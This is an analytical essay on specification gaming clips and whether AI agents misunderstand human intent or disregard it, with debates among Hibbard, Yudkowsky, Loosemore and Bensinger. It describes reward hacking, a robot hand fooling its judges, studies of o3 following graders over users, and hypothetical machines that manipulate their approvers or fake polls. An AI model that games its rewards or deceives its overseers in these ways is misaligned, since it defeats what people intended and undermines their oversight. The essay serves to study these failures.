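# Do specification gaming clips show AI misunderstanding us, or AI not caring what we meant?

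## What the clips show and where they come from

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI published a short video of a speedboat in the computer racing game CoastRunners, steered by a program its researchers had trained. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. This boat turns into an isolated lagoon and circles there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappear. It catches fire, crashes into other boats and goes the wrong way along the track, but its score keeps climbing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in the accompanying post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), that the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

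The boat has since become a stock illustration of what could go wrong with AI. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, described it to policymakers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, still used it as an early example ten years on, and popular videos about AI danger show the footage itself. Two other clips often keep it company. One shows a robot arm flipping over a Lego brick that it should have stacked, the other a robot hand hovering in front of a ball that it should have grasped. ("Clip" here means a short video or animation of this kind, shown to explain AI risk.)

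### How the boat learned to circle

All three agents learned by reinforcement learning. An agent, in this field, is anything that perceives and acts, and the computing society ACM (2025), announcing a Turing Award for two founders of the method, described reward as a signal to the agent "related to the quality of its behavior". The process runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a rule, the reward function, returns a number. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high numbers become more likely in similar situations. Over millions of rounds this drives up a sum of the form

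r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for a little less. The agent does not need to see the reward function, or to have any description of it. It needs only the numbers.

Agents of this period usually learned from scratch. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software platform the company was then using to train its game-playing agents, describes agents that began with random moves and learned only over tens of millions of attempts to favour whatever had happened to bring a reward. The platform sent an agent the pixels of the screen and took back key presses and mouse movements. Where a game displayed a running score, a separate neural network read it off the screen and sent it to the agent as reward.

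CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal racing benchmark. That assumption fails in the lagoon, where three targets reappear after being hit. A target on the way to the finish gives points once, as the boat passes, but a reappearing target can give points for as long as the game runs. With the right timing, the boat can hit all three just as they come back. The agent presumably collected points there during its random early play, and training strengthened whatever behaviour had led to them. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found such behaviours "more or less by accident". The sum above has no term for finishing the race, and fires and collisions mattered only if they reduced the score.

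Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a more technical diagnosis in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. They treat the points as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way because it reaches the final goal too rarely to learn from that alone. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall, unless the added rewards are "potential-based". This roughly means that the agent gains reward for each bit of progress and loses the same amount when it loses that progress, so going round in a loop earns nothing overall. In CoastRunners, the agent gained points each time it hit the targets and never had any taken away.

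### The brick and the wrong face

The second clip comes from a robotics experiment by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and press it onto another within seven and a half seconds. The obvious reward function, which gives one point when the bricks are stacked and zero otherwise, did not work. An arm moving at random almost never stacks two bricks, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. So the team added smaller rewards for the earlier stages. In the published version, the arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack.

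The clip shows what happened with a faulty version of the grasping reward. Popov and colleagues attribute the failure to a "wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues are more exact: the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. That face normally lies on the table, but when the brick is upside down, the face is a full brick's height above the table, even though the brick has not been lifted. The arm learned to flip the brick, which is much easier than grasping, carrying and aligning it.

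This was one of three such accidents the team had while designing the rewards. In another, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the third, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Once the team had corrected the rewards, the trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Someone who sees only the clip could easily mistake the flip, a failure from the design stage, for the result of the experiment.

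### The hand in front of the camera

With the boat and the arm, the trouble lay in a formula. The third clip comes from a project that set out to do without hand-written formulas. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply the goal by judging behaviour. A person watches two video segments of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that account for these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards it predicts for segments A and B, then the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

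exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Equal totals give even odds, and a one-point lead for A gives about a 73 percent chance that the judge prefers A. The network's settings are tuned until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predictor's output as its reward, and the human judges compare examples of its new behaviour. The method could teach behaviour that is hard to define with a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

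A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the camera and the object instead, where it "only appeared to be grasping it", according to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The human judges saw only a flat picture, in which a hand in front of a ball can look just like a hand around it. Training increased the judges' predicted approval, and hovering was enough to get it. The researchers dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. DeepMind's later post credits the clip to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but OpenAI's post, which introduced the work to a general audience, described the incident. The paper's experiments are on walking, balancing and reaching robots and on Atari games.

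The paper does describe a failure similar to the hovering hand. When Christiano and colleagues collected human-style feedback only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it volleyed the ball endlessly. The reward predictor had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

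The training process, as described, can produce a hand that only appears to grasp without any plan to deceive: some early movements happened to look like grasping, the judges preferred them, and the predictor turned that preference into reward. People often say the hand "fooled" or "tricked" its judges, as both companies' posts do, and this is a fair description of the effect.

### A name for the pattern

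Krakovna and colleagues call all of this specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By April 2020 they had collected around 60 examples, partly from older lists and partly from other researchers' contributions. In one, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a bug in the simulator made possible. They use "specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward function. They place the fault in the specification rather than the learning algorithm, because an algorithm that finds a loophole is doing well by the standards of algorithm design.

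The same capacity can produce results that people admire. The 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol startled human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that they have no objective way to place a given solution on it. The flip is a failure because the designers wanted a stack. The definition therefore depends on intent, meaning what the designer or user wanted as opposed to what they wrote down or scored.

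Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy built into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For the boat, the ideal was winning the race, the proxy was a points total, and the revealed behaviour was circling in a lagoon. The hand is a more awkward case, because its proxy came from people's judgments of its behaviour and still differed from what they wanted.

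Behavior can count as specification gaming whether or not the one doing it knows about the gap between what was specified and what was intended. Krakovna and colleagues give the everyday example of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the answers right. The student presumably knows what homework is for. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler, and began hiding trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces to trade one at a time. It is hard to see how the dolphin could have known why anyone wanted the trash.

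### What the agents had to go on

Nobody told any of the three agents in words what the exercise was for. The boat's agent had the screen and the score. A person looking at the same screen recognises a race because they already know something about races, but an agent that starts from random key presses has no such knowledge.

Popov and colleagues gave the arm a list of numbers as input, not a picture. The numbers were the angles and speeds of its nine joints, the position and orientation of each brick, and the distances from the bricks to the point where its fingertips would meet. The word "stack" appears in their paper and in the code name of their reward function, but the arm received neither of these.

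In the wider project that included the hand, Christiano and colleagues gave their paid human judges a short written description of each task and told those rating Atari games to play for five minutes first. They gave the agents no such explanation and removed even indirect hints. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped ending a robot's trial when it fell over, since an early ending would have revealed that falling is bad. Human feedback was then the agent's "only guidance about what it ought to do". The hand could therefore get information about the purpose of grasping only as a predicted level of approval.

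### "Misinterpreted" goals and "common sense"

OpenAI, which made the boat clip, described it in terms of understanding. It wrote in 2016 that designers would have to learn to specify goals so that "they can't be misinterpreted by our AI agents". One remedy it proposed was to train an agent on many similar games, from which it might infer a "common sense" reward function for CoastRunners. That function might put finishing the race first, as in a typical racing game, and give less weight to the quirks of the CoastRunners score. OpenAI called this more like the way a human would play. It also suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course, and adding human judgments. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.

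OpenAI also saw that common sense learned from other games could fail. An agent trained on many racing games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty might wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small in a new setting where the stakes are higher. That would be a misinterpretation in the ordinary sense, a mistaken idea about what matters. It is less clear that the word fits the boat, which had the score but no idea what the score was for. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI described the failure differently, as an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". On its own, that phrase suggests a system that has other measures available and ranks them lower.

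In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR uses "reward hacking" to mean any way a model cheats on a task. METR says the CoastRunners agent could not have known it was cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to work.

People who use the clips to explain AI danger present them as small, real cases of a system pursuing the goal it was given instead of the one its makers intended. Critics reply that the clips show machines failing to understand what people want, while the main argument about AI risk concerns machines that understand perfectly well and pursue something else. Chatbots that usually follow a user's intent can make the clips look out of date, but recent language models that cheat on tasks while able to describe what the user wanted make them look relevant again. The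 two sides disagree about whether viewers can learn anything about systems that understand the intended goal from a clip of a boat that never understood it was meant to race.

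## Misunderstanding, indifference, and having no idea of intent

When someone does the wrong thing after a request, people usually assume either that he misunderstood what the speaker meant or that he understood and didn't care enough. People use both explanations when they argue about specification gaming clips. Neither fits a boat-steering agent whose only information was a screen and a score, so the discussion needs a third term for having no idea of intent. It also needs a fourth, malice, for the hostile machines in films.

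All four terms concern intent, which a specification only approximates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research paper to which OpenAI's post on the boat refers readers, describes reward functions as attempts to capture "the designer's informal intent". A system *misunderstands* when it gives weight to that intent but has a wrong idea of what it is. "Weight" here means influence on what the system does, and implies nothing about feelings. A system is *indifferent* when it has a correct idea of the intent but gives it too little weight to change what it does. It is *intent-blind* when it has no representation of anyone's intent. A *hostile* system knows the intent and gives weight to thwarting it, so it would give something up to frustrate people.

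### A model with a weight in it

Suppose that a system always picks the option with the highest value of

S + w × I

where S is the option's score, I is how well the system thinks the option fits the intent, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight it gives to intent. Nobody should expect to find these quantities inside a neural network. The sum is only an illustration, useful because it keeps apart two faults that can produce the same behaviour.

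Suppose looping in the lagoon scores 120 and finishing the race scores 100, which is roughly the advantage the real boat had over human players. A system with a correct idea of the intent sets I to 1 for finishing and 0 for looping, and a system with a reversed idea swaps those values.

| System | w | Idea of intent | Looping | Finishing | What it does | After learning the true intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
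| Indifferent | 0 | correct | 120 | 100 | loops | loops |
| Indifferent, but cares a little | 10 | correct | 120 | 110 | loops | loops |
| Attentive and well informed | 50 | correct | 120 | 150 | finishes | finishes |
| Mistaken | 50 | reversed | 170 | 100 | loops | finishes |
| Hostile | −50 | correct | 120 | 50 | loops | loops |
| Intent-blind | none | none | 120 | 100 | loops | has no idea to correct |

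A viewer who saw only the boats would see five of them circling and could not tell which was which.

With a correct idea of the intent, the boat finishes only if 100 + w is more than 120, so w must exceed 20, the gap between the two scores. A boat with a smaller positive weight cares a little about the intent but loops anyway, which is why indifference is defined as too little weight rather than none. If a cleverer exploit made looping worth 200, the boat with a weight of 50 would loop too, although nothing about the boat had changed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In the model, a better search can find options with a higher S, so a weight that used to be enough may no longer be.

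Mistakes about intent also come in degrees. At a weight of 50, the boat finishes only if it rates finishing above looping by more than 0.4. A boat that rates finishing at 0.6 and looping at 0.3 has them in the right order but still loops, because looping totals 135 and finishing totals 130. A clearer idea of the intent or a doubled weight would make it finish. For a system like this, it is hard to see what could settle whether it misunderstood or did not care enough, because both descriptions are true.

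Hostility is easier to distinguish from indifference, at least in theory. If the score for finishing rises to 130, the indifferent boat finishes, because finishing now scores higher than looping. The hostile boat keeps looping, which it values at 120 against 80 for finishing, and so gives up ten points to thwart its designers. Nothing in the three clips resembles this. The agents did whatever earned reward, and when the researchers corrected the arm's rewards, it stacked bricks.

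### The information test

The last column of the table suggests testing whether a system's behaviour changes when it is given a correct account of what people wanted and everything else stays the same. With that account, the mistaken boat finishes the race, because its score for finishing rises from 100 to 150 and its score for not finishing falls from 170 to 120. The indifferent boat behaves as before, because it already had the information. Correct information can make a hostile boat behave worse. If it had a reversed idea of the intent, it would finish the race by accident, by 100 to 70, until somebody corrected it.

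The test works only if the system takes in and believes the information, and the information does not also change the score. A manager who explains what she wants while hinting that a bonus depends on it has changed both S and I. If the behaviour stays the same, the system may still have been mistaken, because a system that is both mistaken and indifferent will keep looping after the correction.

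Training can also produce mistakes that resist correction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical system that trades on the stock market. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it gets caught insider trading. This could favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. That is a misunderstanding by the definitions above, but it is profitable, and the training pressure that created it might well restore it after a correction. In the model, I would drift towards whichever option had the higher S.

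Shah and colleagues class this case as misalignment, which they define as knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and not as a mistake. They use "know" very broadly. A system "knows" about a harm if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, even if the system could never state that reason. A biased loan decision therefore counts as misalignment, while a joke about death told to someone at a funeral counts as a mistake if nobody had told the system about the funeral. They count a faulty reward function as such a reason, so if the boat's circling had done any harm, they would have to say that the boat "knew". This usage suits their purpose of sorting harms by remedy, because overseers can in principle find a reason inside the system by examining it, but could not learn about the funeral that way. It is too broad for judging the clips, because it puts a system that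 has no idea of anyone's wishes in the same class as one that understands them well and overrides them.

### A machine that gives weight to intent

The I in the model may look like a philosopher's invention, but researchers have built simple systems that work with something like it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, and not as the definition of it. The robot assumes that she chose a function which led to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. Formally,

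P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good, by the true reward, the behaviour is that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is how skilled the robot takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then turns this round and gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, and doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that takes her reward literally drives straight through any lava it meets. A robot that uses the inference works out that a reward penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests as one ignoring it. Since it can't tell from her reward whether she wants it to avoid lava, it plans cautiously and goes round.

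Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the CoastRunners boat as a case of reward hacking, and it shows how their method could go wrong. Suppose the robot assumes the designers wrote the score with CoastRunners itself in mind, including the lagoon. The score leads to circling there, so the formula treats it as evidence that the designers like circling. The robot would then try to serve the designers' intent but have it backwards, like the mistaken boat in the table. It would do better if it learned that the designers had pictured an ordinary course, where hitting targets and finishing go together. It could then no longer tell from the score which of the two they wanted, and a cautious planner would look for a route that did well on both.

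### The clips under the test

The test can't be run on the real boat agent. A sentence about racing would have reached it, at most, as more pixels. As METR in effect concluded, the agent was intent-blind, meaning it had no idea of intent that the sentence could correct and placed no weight on intent that the test could reveal.

The robot arm also had no idea of intent. Popov and colleagues fixed the flipping by changing the reward function to better reflect what they wanted, which in the model's terms changed S but did not add an I. The corrected arm had no more information about what anyone wanted than the arm that flipped the brick.

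The hovering hand is the clip most likely to mislead someone applying the test, because information did help there. But the white lines that OpenAI added to the scene helped the human judges, who supplied the goal and had lacked a fact about the scene. Their choices then gave the agent a different reward, and it had no more idea than before why anyone would want to grasp a ball.

The hand's failure could still arguably be called a misunderstanding. OpenAI's post describes the reward predictor, the network that learned from the judges' choices, as "the agent's understanding of the goal". If the predictor and the hand form one system, that system relied fully on an estimate of what people liked, and better evidence could correct the estimate. But the estimate was accurate as far as it went, because the predictor's job was to forecast the judges' choices, and they did choose the hovering. It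 contained nothing about what they would have chosen if they had also seen the hand from the side. A forecast of approval is somewhat like a rudimentary idea of intent, so the hand comes closer to misunderstanding than the boat or the arm does, but "blind" still seems the better word.

### A student, an employee and a king

An experiment with American students suggests that copying sometimes comes from misunderstanding rather than indifference, although most people would assume that a student who copies a classmate's homework knows what homework is for. In *Rational Ignorance in Education*, Dee and Jacob randomly chose half of the participating courses and required their students to complete an anti-plagiarism tutorial before handing in papers. In the other courses, 3.3 percent of papers contained plagiarism, defined as sentences or clauses without attribution. The tutorial cut the rate by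 about two percentage points, or nearly two thirds, according to The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper.

This comes close to a real information test, with the usual difficulty that a tutorial on plagiarism may also frighten students. Dee and Jacob surveyed the participants afterwards, and the answers suggested that the tutorial worked by adding to their knowledge, not by making detection or punishment seem more likely. Much of the plagiarism, then, looks like misunderstanding. The third that remained may have been indifference, though some students may have clicked through the tutorial without reading it. It is also easier to use a sentence without attribution out of ignorance than to copy a whole set of answers that way, so copying homework may still be a fair example of indifference.

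Suppose a manager tells a new employee to answer every customer's email within an hour. The employee sends each customer a one-line acknowledgement on time but solves nobody's problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An experienced employee would similarly conclude that the manager wants more than acknowledgements, because otherwise she would have set up an automatic reply. The new employee may not know enough about the business to draw that conclusion, in which case the manager can correct him with one sentence. If he carries on because the monthly report counts only response times, explaining what she meant won't help, and she will have to change the report. He may also be following the rule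 to the letter to make it look foolish, in which case a fuller account of her wishes gives him more ways to do so.

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. The touch, like the boat, has no idea of intent, since it cannot register that bread matters to the king more than a twig does. The god who grants the wish could understand what Midas meant. If he sincerely thought that Midas would enjoy golden bread, he misunderstood. If he foresaw the hunger and granted the wish anyway, he was indifferent, or hostile if he meant to punish the king. The story works as a warning about careless wording on any of these readings, because Midas would have worded his wish differently if he had thought about eating. For it to also be a warning about powerful beings that know what people mean and disregard it, the god must have known what Midas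 meant.

### Whether a machine with no concept of people can be indifferent

The word "indifferent" is empty when applied to most machines. A thermostat takes no notice of its owner's feelings, but only because it has no idea that it has an owner, and calling it indifferent makes it sound like an uncaring person. This report therefore uses a separate term, "blindness", for having no idea of the intent. Only a system with a correct idea of the intent can be indifferent to it, which excludes the thermostat and all three agents in the clips.

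People who say that the boat "did not care" about the race have noticed a real insensitivity to intent, but it belongs to the training process rather than the boat. What the designers wanted could affect the result only through the score they chose. If OpenAI had wanted a boat that circles in a lagoon and catches fire, training with the same score would have produced the same boat, and the same footage would show a success. A selection process of this kind is insensitive to intent whether or not the agent it produces has any idea of people.

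A training process that is insensitive to intent does not have to produce an agent that is indifferent to it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, points out that a flawed reward works against the intended motive, because a system that does what its developers intended will earn less than one that exploits the flaw. This pressure may not be decisive, since a system may never find the exploit during training, and a language model begins with strong tendencies from its earlier training on human text. The result could be an agent that gives intent a great deal of weight, one that knows the intent and overrides it, or one like the boat. Anyone who infers indifference from the training process has to explain why it is more likely than the other outcomes. The clips cannot supply that explanation, because their agents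 had no idea of intent to override.

### Whether the agent is after its score

Another weakness of the model is that it places S inside the agent, as though the boat looked up the points on offer and tried to get as many as it could. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued that this picture of reinforcement learning is wrong in general. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and what the agent ends up pursuing, if anything, is a separate matter. *Two notions of a goal* discusses his argument and distinguishes a goal as a state that an agent aims at from a goal as the measure of success that shaped the agent's tendencies. Points were certainly the boat's goal in the second sense, but it is much less clear that the boat aimed at them, because a habit of turning whenever the screen looks a certain way would produce the same circles.

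An experiment summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that one of the two senses can apply without the other. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The scoring rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, but the agent had learned to go to a place. A similar trial could help show what the boat learned. If the targets were removed from the lagoon, a boat that seeks points should leave, while a boat with a circling habit would keep circling.

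The writer Gwern disagrees with Turner's conclusion. In a reply recorded in the internet forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that optimise for reward. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, holds that a trained system need not have reward as its goal, but that something close to reward is a natural guess. The guess is better for language models than for the boat, because a language model has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has.

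*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, measures this in one such model. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the automatic grader rewards a certain coding style while the user, or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. In effect this is an information test on S, since the researchers changed what the model believed about the scoring and watched what it did. They applied the test to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and found that the grader's preference influenced the model more as the run went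 on. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the difference stayed near zero.

So a trained system can come to act on beliefs about its score, which the boat could not form. Højmark and colleagues add that cheating alone is weak evidence that a system is doing this. A model that always marks difficult software tests as "skip" may be following a narrow habit, without reasoning about what the grader rewards. Conversely, a model that does reason about the grader may behave well for as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

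The definition of indifference does not depend on how this dispute ends. It requires that something outweighs intent. That something is S, which could be a belief about the grader, an ingrained habit, or even a conviction about what is good for people. Shah and colleagues imagine a planning system that knows residents would dislike its design for a city, and fakes polls in the design's favour because it believes they would agree "if they knew better". The system is indifferent to the residents' intent in the sense used here, even if it cares about them.

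Predicting how a system will behave in new circumstances, however, depends a good deal on what drives its behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, makes this point about systems that cheat in training. A system that seeks reward has a reason to find new ways of getting it when new opportunities come up, and a more capable version would find more of them. One that has only a collection of habits suited to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a strategy that nobody has seen before, even if the two were indistinguishable during training.

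## The risk argument about machines that know what we meant

People who use the clips to explain AI risk usually go on to an argument about far more capable systems. Unlike the boat, these would know what their designers wanted, but they would be indifferent to it. The argument has four premises:

1. A very capable system will model human intent well.
2. Knowing what people intend does not by itself produce a motive to serve it.
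3. Programming or training may give a system some other goal.
4. A very capable system that pursues another goal can do great harm.

Such a system could therefore do great harm while knowing that nobody wanted it. In the sum S + w × I, greater capability makes I more accurate but does not raise w. The premises give no probability for any of this, and much depends on the word "may" in the premise about training.

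The argument does not strictly need its opening premise, because a system could do harm without modelling anyone's intent. Proponents include the premise to answer a common reassurance, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what we meant. They accept that it would understand but deny that this helps. Critics have disputed since at least 2006 whether this position is coherent.

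### Smiley faces across the galaxy

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Researchers would build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then wire what these learned into more complex machines as innate values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the plan in a draft book chapter. He asked whether such a machine might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If it did, and it were superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly everything), it might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

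In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) criticized the scenario for its "obvious contradictory assumptions". The assumptions were that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face, although even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that an AI is its code and contains no separate reader to object to it. He said Hibbard was instead picturing an AI that looks over its code and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing. He thought people call an outcome stupid when it is far from what they want. He added that the flaw might go unnoticed because a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, so many smiles outweigh its programmers' frowns.

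The next day Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only specific examples such as primitive neural networks. He also challenged the idea that reinforcement learning can produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness, and this objection is harder to answer.

The supposed contradiction depends on what "tell apart" means. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) separated noticing that two images differ, which is trivial, from deciding which counts as a smile. A machine could see at once that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile and still have a goal that counts both. Better recognition would not necessarily prevent harm, since a machine that recognised human smiles perfectly might wire people's faces into permanent ones. Hibbard's charge of incoherence therefore fails, though he could still doubt that competent people would build a powerful machine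 around such a crude goal.

### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore of Wells College developed the complaint into a full theory in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The paper criticises a scenario from the *New Yorker* in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. MIRI's introduction to the subject had a similar case, with people rewired to be happiest while sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore argues that we would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed such a plan for universal happiness, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

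Loosemore suggests adding checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's planned actions with its programmers' stated intentions. If the machine works out that a drip would maximise happiness, the checking code makes it ask the programmers first, and when they say no, it drops the plan. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and liked it, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anybody before checking. Rewiring them might be more efficient, but he doesn't see why efficiency should override the machine's other instructions.

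The two men have different instructions in mind. "Maximise approval" makes approval another score, which a machine can raise by manipulating the people who give it, much as the hovering hand earned its judges' approval without grasping anything. "Do nothing until they approve" limits what the machine may do, and rewiring people without asking would break that limit. Loosemore's version is safer, although a machine strongly driven to get approval could still phrase the question to make a yes more likely.

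Loosemore thinks a machine that ignored its programmers' protests would have a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements with clear meanings, derives new statements by logic, and picks actions that maximise the expected value of an explicit goal. He thinks that people who write about the drip also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under this doctrine, a machine may hold a conclusion with any degree of probability, but once it has reached one, it cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong. Yet a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to stop a search because it lacks resources. Loosemore thinks no intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction of knowing it was fallible while behaving as though it were not.

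Loosemore's alternative, "swarm relaxation", has no single statement of the goal. Very many simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints, and the system can break any one of them if enough others outweigh it. Suppose the drip scores 10 for happiness but breaks 200 constraints worth 0.1 each, on matters such as consent, bodily harm and what people say when asked. The plan totals minus 10, and an error in the wording of the happiness goal would not be enough to make it acceptable. Loosemore counts the roughly seven billion human beings as working general intelligences of the swarm type, and he counts none of the logical type. He even expects a logical machine to notice the flaw in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm system, with the checking code stored as securely as possible.

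The 200 constraints protect people only if something has given those constraints weight. A swarm that knew all about consent but had no constraint favouring it could take the whole context into account and still choose the drip. Some of the seven billion people Loosemore uses as examples have understood others' wishes very well and acted against them.

The doctrine has a similar gap. According to Loosemore, the scenarios make sense only if the nanny tells its programmers, "I don't care." But a machine could say this without thinking itself infallible. It might accept everything the programmers told it about what they had meant, leaving no false belief for them to correct. The predicted self-repair also requires a machine that treats a mismatch with its makers' intentions as a fault, and such a machine already gives those intentions weight.

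### A map of our values

Rob Bensinger, a writer on Yudkowsky's side of the dispute, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 post called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man thinks this should be impossible, because the machine is neither stupid nor weak and nobody built it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that it is indifferent. A superintelligence's detailed knowledge of the world will include the man's values, perhaps in more detail than he could give himself, but knowing his values doesn't make them its goals.

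A natural objection is that if the machine will know what we mean, we should program it to do what we mean. Bensinger replies that people program only a "seed", an early system that improves itself or builds its successors, and the seed may not yet be able to work out what "do what we mean" involves. The programmers therefore have to spell it out in terms the seed can use, and their mistakes become part of its goals. The superintelligence that grows from the seed will recognise those mistakes but have no reason to correct them, because it uses the goals that contain them to decide what to correct. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Bensinger conceded that the idea of a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values may make no sense. The danger he described there came from an earlier AI that was smart enough to program its own superiors but too dumb to understand those values.

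This also gives him an answer to Hibbard's question about learning. Intelligence helps with nearly every goal, so a system whose goals are slightly wrong still has a reason to become more intelligent. It can also learn from its errors, because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail. Friendliness helps with far fewer goals, and it is much harder to arrange for the world to reward correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

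Another commenter under the same essay objected that Bensinger separates the system's goals from everything else it learns. If its moral sense could develop along with its other abilities, the commenter suggested, each generation of AI might improve at both. Bensinger's argument allows for such a system, but he argues that somebody has to build it that way, because a machine that keeps revising its goals towards what its makers meant must already have a motive to do so.

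Although their tone suggests less agreement, Bensinger and Loosemore both think a machine would be much safer if it truly wanted to check with people. Loosemore treats giving it that desire as a sensible design choice that any competent team would make. Bensinger thinks how to do this is the unsolved problem, so a proposal that assumes the machine has the desire leaves the problem unsolved.

### Perverse instantiation and contraception

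The best-known statement of the same point comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a case in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins. If the programmers forbade it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them, according to a summary published by the technology think tank IEET. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

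Bostrom then considers the objection that a superintelligence must know this isn't what anyone meant. He replies, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make people happy, so what the programmers meant when they wrote the code matters to it only as far as it helps with that goal. The passage shows that a machine could fully understand what we meant and still pursue a perverse plan, though Bostrom stipulates the goal that makes it do so.

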